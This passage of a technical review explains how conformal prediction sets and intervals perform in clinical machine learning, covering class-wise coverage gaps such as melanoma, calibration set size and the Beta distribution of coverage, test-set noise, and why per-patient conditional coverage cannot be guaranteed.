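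Carvisiglia and colleagues also predicted the time to a dementia diagnosis for 1,643 people in a long-running American study, 404 of whom were diagnosed during follow-up. For predictions made after two years, 81% of the uncalibrated upper limits and 75% of the calibrated ones were infinite. The researchers could check coverage only among people with a diagnosis. In that group, the upper limits held for 96.4% of people without calibration and 92.7% with it, and the lower limits held for 71.8% without calibration and 86.8% with it.

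The calibrated figures are closer to 90%, but people diagnosed during a study tend to be those who develop dementia early. Even correct limits would seem too late for them, so the upper limits would hold too often and the lower limits too rarely. The true coverage of either method in these data is therefore unknown.

### How much of the evidence concerns training residuals?

Of these four clinical datasets, only the Parkinson's records provide a direct test of the naive interval, and both papers use the same 631 patients. The other three studies tested different uncalibrated intervals, which came from a Bayesian model, quantile regression and survival curves. Barber and colleagues also used training residuals in experiments on three real datasets, one of them a health survey, and found under-coverage in some settings.

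The fall from 80% to 52.5% therefore comes from one group of patients and one very flexible model, so we shouldn't assume the same loss elsewhere. A least-squares regression with ten predictors and thousands of patients should lose almost no coverage, while a boosted model fitted to a few hundred patients could plausibly lose as much.

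## What happens to coverage in clinical classification?

A model that predicts a diagnosis gives each possible label a probability. Labels can't be subtracted to give a residual, so the nonconformity score is calculated from these probabilities instead. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) begins with the simplest score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the patient's true label. As in regression, q is the k-th smallest score in the calibration set. The prediction set for a new patient contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

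Suppose a skin clinic has 19 calibration patients and a model that chooses between a common mole, a benign keratosis (a harmless wart-like growth) and melanoma. If the model gave melanoma a probability of 0.30 for a patient who did have melanoma, that patient's score is 0.70. For a 90% target, q is the 18th smallest score. If that is 0.75, the clinic keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.25:

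| New patient | Mole | Keratosis | Melanoma | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | mole |
| B | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.36 | mole, melanoma |
| C | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | all three |

The rank argument applies to this score too, so marginal coverage is at least 90% however poor the probabilities are.

This method can return an empty set, which never contains the correct label. If q were 0.55, a label would need a probability of at least 0.45 to be included, and patient C would get no diagnosis. Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, tested the method on CT images of 11 organs with a 90% target. Coverage was only 80.5%, and 18.0% of the sets were empty. About 98% of the non-empty sets contained the correct label. The calibration images were probably easier for the network than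 the test images, which made q too small.

### Adding labels in order of probability

Adaptive prediction sets use a different score, which is the sum of the label probabilities from the most probable label down to and including the true one. As before, q is the k-th smallest score. For a new patient, the analyst adds labels to the set from most to least probable until their total probability reaches q.

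If q is 0.97 in the skin clinic, patient A's set needs two labels, because mole alone has a probability of 0.92 and adding keratosis brings the total to 0.98. Patients B and C get all three labels. The set always has at least one label, but the last label often takes the total well past q, which pushes coverage above the target. A randomised version sometimes leaves out the last label to bring coverage back down. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) adds a penalty to the score for labels far down the list, which keeps the sets smaller.

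### Trusting the model's own probabilities

The naive method skips calibration and adds labels until the model's raw probabilities total 90%, so patient A gets "mole" and patient B gets "mole, melanoma". This method has no coverage guarantee because the model's probabilities are only estimates. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) explains that if they were the true probabilities, the sets would contain the right label at least 90% of the time.

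Naive prediction sets can have low coverage when the model is overconfident. Suppose a model gives its top diagnosis a probability of 95% for every patient but is right for only 80% of them. The naive set then always contains only that diagnosis, so its coverage is 80%. A network that overfits can easily become overconfident, because training pushes up the probability it assigns to each training patient's true label.

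Medical image models have inaccurate probabilities. In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on retinal images ranged from 4 to 15 percentage points across five pretrained models. Conformal sets reached their target coverage in every case.

Yet in clinical comparisons the naive rule has mostly erred in the other direction. Hirsch and Goldberger (2024), in *A conformalized learning of a prediction set*, tested it on CT images of 11 organs and on microscope images of 8 types of kidney cell. They first applied temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a network's probabilities with a single constant to bring confidence closer to accuracy. With a 90% target, the results were:

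| Method | Organs: coverage and labels per set | Kidney cells: coverage and labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 95.0%, 2.65 | 94.5%, 2.68 |
| Adaptive sets, randomised | 92.2%, 2.29 | 91.2%, 2.34 |
| Adaptive sets, randomised, with penalty | 90.0%, 2.26 | 89.8%, 2.32 |

The naive sets were too large, probably because the last label usually carried the total well beyond 90%. (The paper also reports ordinary adaptive sets with 4.10 labels and 89.9% coverage for the organs. That can't be right, because both rules add labels in the same order, so the larger sets should have had at least the 95.0% coverage of the naive ones.)

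In *Distribution-Free Federated Learning with Conformal Predictions* (2021), the naive rule reached 100% coverage by listing eight of nine tissue types for every image of colon tissue. The network must have spread its probability almost evenly over the labels. Conformal sets were much smaller and also met the coverage target.

In these two image studies, the naive rule of using raw probabilities mainly made the lists longer, and neither study found a coverage shortfall like the one training residuals produced in the Parkinson's data. A hospital still can't tell in advance whether its own model's lists will include the true diagnosis too often or too rarely. It needs labelled patients to find out, and once it has them, it can use them for conformal calibration.

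### Why melanoma gets less coverage than moles

Coverage can be correct overall and still differ widely between diagnoses. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) showed this in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* using HAM10K, a collection of skin images with seven diagnoses. They trained five networks, which classified 77.8% of images correctly on average. For each network, they built adaptive prediction sets using ten draws of 500 calibration images. Overall coverage was close to the target, but it was above the target for common moles and below it for each of the other six diagnoses, including melanoma.

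About two thirds of the images in HAM10K show common moles. Moles therefore supply most of the calibration scores, and a network trained mainly on moles tends to give them high probabilities. With a single threshold for all patients, the prediction sets then miss few moles. A 90% target allows the sets to miss the correct diagnosis for 10% of all patients, and if every miss falls on the third of patients with another diagnosis, the sets miss 30% of that group. The sets could miss every case of a diagnosis that affects 2% of patients, and overall coverage would barely change.

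Rare diagnoses get lower coverage only if they are also harder for the model to classify, which they often are because it was trained on fewer examples. If the scores had the same distribution for every diagnosis, one threshold would give them all the same coverage. Common diagnoses can be hard too. Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, graded narrowing of the spinal canal as none, mild, moderate or severe. Overall coverage was 90%, but it was lower for mild and moderate narrowing than for either extreme. The middle grades can be confused with the grade on either side, and radiologists also find them harder to tell apart. Coverage also varied by position in the spine, from 98.6% at the highest disc, where narrowing is rare, to 83.2% at the disc where it was most severe on average.

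Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, give coverage for each diagnosis in a larger skin dataset, with 3,790 calibration images and 7,581 test images. They used the simple score and an 80% target. With one of their two networks, the results were:

| Skin lesion | Share of images | Top label correct | Coverage |
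|---|---|---|---|
| Other or unknown | 49% | 93.9% | 92.5% |
| Common mole | 26% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| Melanoma | 10% | 65.9% | 53.6% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 7% | 84.9% | 77.5% |
| Benign keratosis | 5% | 63.9% | 65.1% |
| Actinic keratosis | 2% | 50.3% | 45.9% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 1% | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| All | 100% | 85.8% | 80.7% |

Overall coverage is on target, but the sets miss almost half of the melanomas, partly because the 80% target is below the network's accuracy. The network's top label was right for 85.8% of images, so the method has to discard some correct answers, which it does by returning empty sets. For six of the seven lesion types, coverage was lower than the accuracy of the top label. A 90% target would presumably have improved melanoma coverage, but not necessarily to 90%.

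The same researchers found a wider gap in photographs of mouth lesions. With an 80% target, coverage was 84.0% overall but 44.1% (15 of 34) for oral cancer. With so few cancers, the true figure is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be near 80%. After the researchers added 750 computer-generated cancer images to the training set, coverage of cancer rose to 76.2%, while coverage of benign lesions fell from 83.8% to 67.2%. The second test set contained 50 more cancers, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that better training on a rare diagnosis can shift the misses to other diagnoses without eliminating them.

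### A separate threshold for each diagnosis

The standard remedy is group-wise calibration, with each diagnosis as a group. (The literature calls it Mondrian conformal prediction.) The analyst calculates one q from the calibration patients with melanoma, another from those with moles, and so on. For a new patient, the analyst then tests each label against its own threshold. The rank argument now works within each diagnosis, so that for every label y

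P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α.

Calibrating each class separately makes the prediction sets larger. Suppose q is 0.92 for melanoma in the skin clinic and 0.50 for moles. The clinic now includes melanoma whenever its probability is at least 0.08. A patient with probabilities of 0.85 for a mole, 0.10 for melanoma and 0.05 for keratosis used to get "mole" and now gets "mole, melanoma". Many patients with harmless moles will have melanoma in their sets, because this model cannot otherwise include it for 90% of the people who have it.

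Each diagnosis also needs its own calibration patients, at least nine for a 90% coverage target. With fewer, the method has to include that diagnosis in every patient's prediction set. Mehrtens and colleagues doubt that hospitals can collect enough cases of rare conditions, and note that any extra cases might be more useful for training the classifier.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes* (Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) shows that a calibration set can have few or no patients for many diagnoses. The researchers predicted the main discharge diagnosis of intensive care patients in Boston from their admission notes, using three datasets with 356, 423 and 1,054 possible diagnoses. For each dataset, they drew 50 calibration sets of 1,000 patients, which contained on average 166, 255 and 313 of the diagnoses respectively. Fewer than one diagnosis in six had ten or more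 calibration patients.

The table shows coverage averaged over diagnoses, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one, and the mean number of labels per prediction set. The target coverage was 90%.

| Method | 356 diagnoses | 423 diagnoses | 1,054 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 55.1%, 12 labels | 66.6%, 17 labels | 61.7%, 28 labels |
| One threshold per diagnosis | 34.9%, 16 labels | 38.9%, 20 labels | 23.7%, 21 labels |
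| Rare diagnoses grouped by body system | 65.5%, 33 labels | 71.8%, 31 labels | 67.0%, 68 labels |
| Raw probabilities | 62.1%, 15 labels | 67.4%, 18 labels | 60.9%, 28 labels |

Separate thresholds gave the worst coverage, although they were meant to help rare diagnoses. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which holds only if the analyst includes any diagnosis absent from the calibration set in every patient's set. The researchers' version never includes such diagnoses. In the largest dataset, including them would add about 741 diagnoses to every patient's set. A hospital with so few calibration patients must either give up the guarantee or give doctors a list too long to be useful.

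For diagnoses with at least ten calibration patients, separate thresholds worked as intended, with average coverage of 92% to 93%. A single threshold gave these diagnoses 96% to 98%, which was higher than necessary. For diagnoses with one to nine calibration patients, separate thresholds gave only 63% to 67%. A shortfall of this kind follows from the rank argument. If the analyst uses the largest available score as the threshold, coverage is 50% for a diagnosis with one calibration patient and 67% for a diagnosis with two.

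Papaioannou and colleagues propose a compromise in which a diagnosis with at least ten calibration patients keeps its own threshold, and a rarer one uses a threshold calculated from all patients whose diagnoses involve the same body system. A rare heart disease, for example, uses the threshold for all circulatory diseases. For diagnoses with one to nine calibration patients, this raised coverage to between 78% and 83%. Coverage remained below 90%, probably because common diagnoses, which are easier to predict, largely determine the shared threshold. The averages in the table also include diagnoses with no test patients, which may lower the figures for every method.

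The raw-probability rule did about as well as a single conformal threshold by this measure, and temperature scaling improved it by 2 to 4 points. The raw-probability rule has no coverage guarantee, but the guarantee for a single conformal threshold doesn't apply to individual diagnoses either.

### When there are only two answers

Prediction sets are most useful when there are many possible labels. In *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, Pontikos, Woof and colleagues (2025) used retinal scans to predict which of 63 genes had caused a patient's eye disease. At a 90% coverage target, the conformal sets contained 8.1 genes on average and had 90.5% coverage. A list of eight genes can help a geneticist decide where to look first.

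Many clinical questions have only two answers, such as benign or malignant. A non-empty prediction set can then contain "benign", "malignant" or both. A set with both always includes the right answer but gives the doctor no information. When Mehrtens and colleagues merged the seven HAM10K diagnoses into benign and malignant, most prediction sets at high coverage targets contained both.

They also point out that very different systems can have the same 90% coverage. One model might return the correct single label for 80% of patients, both labels for 10%, and the wrong single label for 10%. Another might return both labels for 90% of patients and the wrong single label for the other 10%, so every definite answer it gives is wrong.

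### Acting only on single-label sets

Conformal prediction's 90% coverage is an average over prediction sets of all sizes, so it may not hold for sets that contain one label. It therefore doesn't justify acting on the model's answer when the set contains one label and referring all other patients to a specialist. Mehrtens and colleagues found several publications that do this to improve accuracy.

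With two possible labels, the single-label sets are actually less reliable than the overall figure. A set with both labels can't miss. So unless some sets are empty, every miss falls on a patient with a single label, and

accuracy of single-label sets = 1 − (share of misses)/(share of single-label sets).

If coverage is 90% and 68% of patients get a single label, that label is correct for 1 − 0.10/0.68, or 85%, of them. If only half of the patients get a single label, it is correct for 80% of them.

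Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, provide a small clinical example. They predicted coronary artery disease with a random forest and tested it on 60 patients, with a 90% target. They divided the other patients into training and calibration sets 15 times, which gave 15 prediction sets for each test patient, and compared three ways of combining them:

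| Labels kept | Patients with a single label | Correct single labels | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in any of the 15 sets | 29 | 29 (100%) | 100% |
| Those in most of the 15 sets | 41 | 39 (95.1%) | 96.7% |
| Those in all 15 sets | 57 | 50 (87.7%) | 86.7% |

Without any conformal step, the forest's top prediction was correct for 51 of the 60 patients (85%), so the single labels produced under the strictest rule were hardly more reliable. The majority vote did better, but only by leaving 19 patients without a definite answer. With so few patients, these differences are imprecise.

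With more labels, single-label sets can exceed the target coverage, as they did in the seven-diagnosis HAM10K test. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network, whose more confident predictions are usually more accurate. A hospital could get the same benefit by selecting patients for whom the model's top probability is high.

Ghosh and colleagues turn ambiguous prediction sets into single labels. When the top label for a mouth lesion is "potentially malignant" but the set contains other labels, their rule picks the most probable of those others. This raised accuracy for oral cancer from 64.3% to 82.1% but lowered it for potentially malignant lesions from 84.8% to 80.2%. Doctors may well accept that trade-off, but the new labels have no coverage guarantee.

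Selective classification does offer a guarantee for single answers. The model answers only when its top probability is at least some threshold λ, and the analyst uses calibration patients to choose λ so that

P(top label is correct | top probability ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds unless the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance, and the analyst chooses how much of that risk, δ, to accept. For any candidate threshold λ, the analyst counts the errors among the calibration patients above it and works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. A clinic that wants 95% accuracy with δ = 5%, and has fixed λ in advance, needs at least 59 calibration patients above the threshold even if the model is right about all of them, because a model with 95% accuracy has a 4.8% chance of getting 59 in a row right.

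Raising λ usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves fewer calibration patients with which to guarantee that accuracy. In experiments by Mehrtens and colleagues, the guaranteed accuracy therefore began to fall once the model declined too many cases. The guarantee also holds only on average across the patients who get an answer. A model could meet it by answering for easy moles while making most of its mistakes on the few melanomas it does not decline.

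### Labels that experts would not have listed

Even a set that contains the true diagnosis can mislead a doctor if the other labels in it are implausible. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, checked this with cervical smears from a rural hospital in Kenya. Four experts each labelled 438 small image tiles as normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality or artefact. The experts often disagreed, and the researchers took the majority label as the true one. They then tested three conformal methods with three networks. Coverage of the majority label, as a range over the networks, was:

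| Target | Simple score | Adaptive sets | Adaptive sets with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89–93% | 94–96% | 97–98% |
| 90% | 81–86% | 91–94% | 92–94% |
| 80% | 68–71% | 86–89% | 89–93% |

The simple score's coverage fell below every target. The test tiles were probably not exchangeable with the calibration tiles. The test tiles came from only 25 slides, and 9% showed high-grade abnormalities, compared with 4% of the calibration tiles. The adaptive methods had enough excess coverage to meet the targets despite this difference.

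The researchers then compared each set with all the labels the four experts had given the tile. The two matched exactly for only about a third of the tiles. With the adaptive method and a 95% target, the sets contained just over two labels on average. For a typical tile, no expert had chosen about 30% of the labels in the set, and the set left out about a quarter of the labels the experts had chosen.

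This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns only the majority label. But a doctor who sees "low-grade or high-grade abnormality" will probably assume both are real possibilities. Hagos and colleagues warn that including the correct label may make the others seem more credible than they are.

A small prediction set also does not show that the image is of a kind the model can classify. When the researchers gave the three networks images of bone marrow cells, to which none of the diagnoses applied, the sets grew larger for only one network.

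## How many calibration patients are enough?

The conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets, but a hospital will normally calibrate a model once and then use it on many patients. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this mismatch is dangerous. Because the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, clinicians may conclude that size doesn't matter.

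Before a hospital calibrates, every future patient has a 90% chance of being covered. After it calibrates, the misses are concentrated in hospitals that happened to draw an unlucky calibration set. They therefore overstate slightly when they also say that the guarantee presumes frequent recalibration on fresh patients.

### The coverage that one calibration produces

Suppose that the scores are continuous and the patients are independent draws from one population. If each calibration error is replaced by its percentile in that population, the n percentiles are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. The interval's actual coverage is the percentile of q, which is the k-th smallest of them, and a standard result gives its distribution:

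coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

The mean of this distribution is (n + 1 − l)/(n + 1), which equals the k/(n + 1) from the earlier proof. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, and that the lower tail determines how often a calibration set yields poor coverage.

Coverage is below 85% when q is smaller than the population's 85th percentile of errors. Because q is the l-th largest calibration error, this happens when at most l − 1 of the n calibration patients are among the 15% of the population with the largest errors. With ten patients and a 90% target, l is 1 and q is the largest of the ten errors, so coverage is below 85% when none of the ten patients is in that 15%. The probability of this is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%.

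The same calculation gives these figures for a 90% target:

| Calibration patients | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage that 95% of calibrations exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 19.7% | 74.1% |
| 19 | 6.5 points | 19.8% | 77.4% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11.2% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% | 84.8% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 0.001% | 88.4% |

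The hospital in the earlier example, with its 19 calibration patients, is at least as likely to have coverage below 85% as a hospital with ten, because rounding up raises coverage more for the smaller set. The 91% coverage in the radiotherapy study was an average over many random splits, but a clinic that calibrated once on 50 such patients would have about a one-in-nine chance of coverage below 85%.

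Even with 100 calibration patients, coverage falls below the 90% target in around 46% of calibrations and below 86% in around 10%, according to *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025).

### The experiment on colon tissue

Kladny and colleagues checked the theory with a network that sorted microscope images of colon tissue into nine tissue types. They trained the network on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They split one part into many calibration sets of 10 to 200 images and used the other to measure the coverage each set produced. The target coverage was 90%.

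With ten calibration images, coverage was below 85% in 19% of calibrations, close to the 19.7% that the Beta distribution predicts. With 50 images, coverage varied less but still sometimes fell below 85%; the predicted share is 11%. With 200 images, Kladny and colleagues report no coverage below 85%, although the theory still predicts it in about one calibration in 67. Average coverage was above 90% at all three sizes, consistent with the usual guarantee.

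The agreement is unsurprising because the calibration images were a random sample from the same collection as the test images, so the experiment is more a check of the theorem than a medical finding. Calibrating on ten images from a single patient could work less well, because those images would probably resemble each other.

### Setting a floor under coverage

A hospital that can calibrate only once may prefer a different promise: with 95% confidence, its own coverage will be at least some chosen floor. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction already provides promises of this kind. Let the floor be 1 − E and let δ be the accepted risk of ending up below it. If the patients are independent draws from one population, intervals calibrated at level α reach the floor with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

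P(B ≤ l − 1) ≤ δ

where B is the number of successes in n trials that each succeed with probability E. This is the count of hard patients again. For continuous scores the condition is exact, so intervals that violate it do not have the promised confidence. With ties it is still sufficient. Vovk notes that the result also follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions.

Suppose a hospital has 100 calibration patients and wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. Here E is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, and the analyst looks for the largest l that meets the condition:

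1. The chance that at most five of the 100 patients belong to the hardest 10% is 5.8%, which is slightly too high.
2. The chance that at most four do is 2.4%, which is low enough, so l − 1 is 4 and l is 5.
3. The analyst therefore sets q to the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. This is what an ordinary conformal interval with a 95% target does.

So the hospital sets its target coverage at 95% to be confident of getting 90%. This makes the intervals about a fifth wider if the errors are normally distributed, and wider still if the errors are long-tailed, as in the Parkinson's data.

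The extra margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. The target has to be 96% with 50 patients, 93.5% with 200 and 91.5% with 1,000. A finite interval with this guarantee needs at least 29 patients. With n patients, even an interval based on the largest calibration error has a 0.9ⁿ risk of coverage below 90%, and that risk is 5.2% for 28 patients and 4.7% for 29, just under the 5% limit. The hospital with 19 patients can't have this guarantee, because using its largest error, 9.0 days, would still leave a 13.5% risk.

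Vovk also gives a formula that needs no binomial tables:

α ≤ E − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

It is simple but stricter than necessary. To guarantee a 90% coverage floor with 1,000 calibration patients, it requires a target of 93.9%, although 91.5% is enough. With fewer than about 150 patients, it gives no usable target for that floor.

Kladny and colleagues consider guarantees of this type useful only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic, since 100 patients are enough for a 90% floor if the hospital accepts wider intervals. However, a small calibration set can't provide a floor close to the target. For continuous scores, this limit comes from the real spread in coverage, which the binomial condition describes, rather than from a weakness in the mathematics.

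Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, who work on engineering simulations, propose the same adjustment and supply software for it. One equation in their paper mistakenly sets the probability that coverage falls below the floor to the desired confidence, such as 95%, instead of the remaining 5%. The version in an appendix is correct. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a similar rule and includes a version for coverage over a fixed number of future cases instead of the long run.

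A guarantee about a batch of future patients may suit a ward better, because a ward has few enough patients for chance to affect their coverage too. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of coverage in such a batch. Under that distribution, with 100 calibration patients and a 90% target, there is a 41% chance that more than ten of the next 100 patients fall outside their intervals. Raising the target to 95% lowers that chance to about 5%.

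### Choosing the size in advance

A hospital that is still collecting data can turn the calculation round and ask how many patients would keep coverage close to the target. Marques tabulates the answers. These are for a 90% target and a 95% probability that coverage ends up within the stated margin:

| Margin around 90% | Calibration patients needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 14 |
| 5 points | 128 |
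| 1 point | 3,448 |
| 0.5 points | 13,821 |

A common rule of thumb is 1,000 calibration patients, which usually gives coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. That range is probably precise enough for most clinical purposes, since few decisions depend on the difference between 89% and 90%. Halving a margin this small takes four times as many patients. Hospitals that calibrate separately within groups need these numbers of patients in each group.

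Some researchers choose the size of the calibration set by trial. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), a study of brain volumes, tried setting aside between 1% and 30% of the training data, compared coverage and interval width on a validation set, and settled on 20%, or 414 people. If each person contributes one score, the standard deviation of coverage at a 90% target is about 1.5 percentage points. Such a trial is a sensible way to see how the split affects width, but a poor way to choose between sizes by their coverage, because average coverage barely depends on size and much of the difference between two runs is chance.

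The width also varies between calibration sets. *PRESCCO* attributes this to q lying in the tail of the errors, where there are few patients, so changing a few of them can move q a long way. This matters because the paper uses the intervals to find people with Huntington disease whose test scores are unusual for their stage, and an interval that is too short or too long changes who counts as unusual. In simulations, the paper's own estimate of the half-width was four to thirty times less variable than the conformal ones. That estimate relies on models of how long patients take to reach a disease event and how long they stay in the study, and at least one of those models has to be right. A small study can therefore get more stable widths by making such assumptions, but its intervals are then no longer distribution-free.

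### Is an observed shortfall more than chance?

Researchers see coverage only on a test set, which adds its own noise. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) describes the two steps: the calibration sample determines the true coverage of the intervals, and the test sample determines how far the observed figure strays from it. If the target is c, with n calibration cases and m test cases, the standard deviation of observed coverage is roughly

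√(c(1 − c)(1/n + 1/m))

With 100 calibration patients, 100 test patients and a 90% target, the standard deviation of observed coverage is 4.2 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 84% would not be unusual. A very large test set would reduce the standard deviation only to 3.0 points, because the variation from the calibration sample would remain.

A study of white blood cells shows why the two sources need separating. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, sorted microscope images of single cells into nine types. They calibrated on 1,282 images and tested on 3,205. Coverage was slightly below all three targets:

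| Target | Observed coverage | Shortfall | Standard deviation, test noise only | Standard deviation, both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.2% | 0.8 points | 0.38 points | 0.72 points |
| 90% | 89.7% | 0.3 points | 0.53 points | 0.99 points |
| 80% | 79.7% | 0.3 points | 0.71 points | 1.32 points |

The last two columns treat the images as independent. On that assumption, the shortfall at 95% is 2.1 standard deviations of test noise, so the true coverage of these particular sets is probably a little under 95%. With calibration noise included, the shortfall is only 1.1 standard deviations. A valid procedure would fall at least that far short about 13% of the time, so the result doesn't suggest that the method failed. The other two shortfalls are well within the range expected by chance. All three come from the same calibration and test images, so they aren't independent evidence of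 a problem.

However, the images are not independent, because each patient contributed about 200 of them, and cells from one blood smear share its staining and the patient's disease. The test images came from 16 patients and the calibration images from about six, and the split rightly kept each patient's images together. If the correlation between misses within a patient were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, 200 images from one patient would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the standard deviation at the 90% target would rise from 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points.

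The shortfalls would then be even less surprising, but so would much larger ones. The study could hardly distinguish 90% coverage from 85% in new patients, so the closeness of the observed coverage to the targets is weak evidence too. Holding the calibration images out of training does not satisfy exchangeability, although the paper says it does. As with the voxels in the radiotherapy study, only the patients can reasonably count as exchangeable, and six patients are fewer than the nine required for a 90% target.

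Mehmood and colleagues cautiously say that coverage below the target doesn't prove the method invalid, but does rule out claiming that the test met the target. They are less careful with a second collection of images, where they calibrated on 1,000 and tested on another 1,000. In a table, they mark 94.6% as missing the 95% target and 90.2% as meeting the 90% target. These results differ from their targets by only 0.4 and 0.2 points, while the standard deviations are at least 1.0 and 1.3 points, so neither result is strong evidence that the method missed or met its target.

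A hospital with 200 held-out patients could calibrate on 100 and test on the other 100, which would give it a rough check on intervals whose coverage has a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. Calibrating on all 200 lowers the standard deviation to 2.1 points but leaves no patients for a check. If the test patients would be a random half of the same records, calibrating on all 200 is probably better, because the test could detect little besides bad luck or a programming error. Patients who arrive later are more useful for testing because they can also show whether the population has changed.

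## Which patients can be missed when overall coverage is right?

Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients get intervals with 93% coverage, and the other 10% get intervals with 63% coverage. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, which is the target. Measuring overall coverage on a test set wouldn't reveal the gap between the two groups, and a larger calibration set wouldn't fix it, because q is already right for the mixture of patients.

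An ordinary model can produce a gap this large. If every interval has the same width and the errors are normally distributed, the smaller group's coverage falls to 63% when its errors are about twice as spread out as everyone else's. The same problem occurs in real data, including the hardest fifth of American hospital stays and the melanomas in the skin-image datasets.

The smaller a group is, the lower its coverage can be while overall coverage stays on target. If a group makes up a share δ of patients and accounts for every miss, its coverage is 1 − α/δ, where α is the overall miss rate. With a 90% target, a group with 20% of the patients could have 50% coverage, and a group with 10% could have none. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure.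 Ranges with 95% marginal coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25 if such patients are rare enough and coverage for the rest is above 95%.

### Is it this patient's own 90%?

A patient who hears "there is a 90% chance that you will go home within this range" will naturally take the figure to be about people like them. For a patient with features x, such as age, diagnosis and blood results, that figure would be the conditional coverage

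P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x).

Conditional coverage is the probability that the interval contains the true outcome for patients with a given set of features. Marginal coverage averages this probability over all patients. In the example above, marginal coverage could be 90% while conditional coverage is 93% for most patients and 63% for the rest.

Medical papers often confuse overall coverage with coverage for individual patients. In the statistics blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman cites a *Nature Medicine* commentary that credits conformal prediction with "personalized measures of uncertainty". She suggests that people are misled because the method uses the patient's own data to build the set. The method can produce a larger set for a difficult image than for an easy one and still have the wrong coverage for both.

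Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) come close to this misreading in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*. They print a percentage beside each label in a prediction set, for example 85.44% for a mole and 5.74% for melanoma, and call such percentages guarantees. The percentages seem to be the network's own probabilities, which conformal calibration does not correct. The guarantee applies to the whole set, and only on average over patients.

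Hullman also warns against the opposite mistake of implying, as some sceptical papers do, that conformal prediction can never offer more than marginal coverage. Some methods guarantee coverage for particular classes or groups.

### Why nobody can promise 90% for every profile

Ideally, conditional coverage would be at least 1 − α for almost every patient profile x, whatever the distribution of the data. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can achieve this from finite data when the features are continuous. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every profile that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

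A patient aged 63.27 years may have blood results measured so finely that no calibration patient shares them. Patients with nearly identical profiles might all stay in hospital for 500 days. If this group is rare enough, the hospital's records will almost certainly include nobody from it, so the hospital cannot tell from its records whether the group exists. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every patient profile, whatever the distribution, must therefore include 500 days in this patient's interval about 90% of the time. The same is true of 5,000 days or any other number, so the interval's average length is infinite.

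A program that gives a random nine patients in ten an infinite range and the rest an empty one meets the 90% coverage requirement, but it's useless.

Real outcomes rarely change this abruptly. If analysts assume that outcomes change smoothly with the features, they can get close to the right conditional coverage in very large samples, but the guarantee is then no longer distribution-free. The result also doesn't apply to features with only a few possible values. A model that uses only sex and smoking status has four profiles, and a hospital can calibrate within each. But 20 yes-or-no features produce over a million profiles, and nine calibration patients for each would require more than nine million patients.

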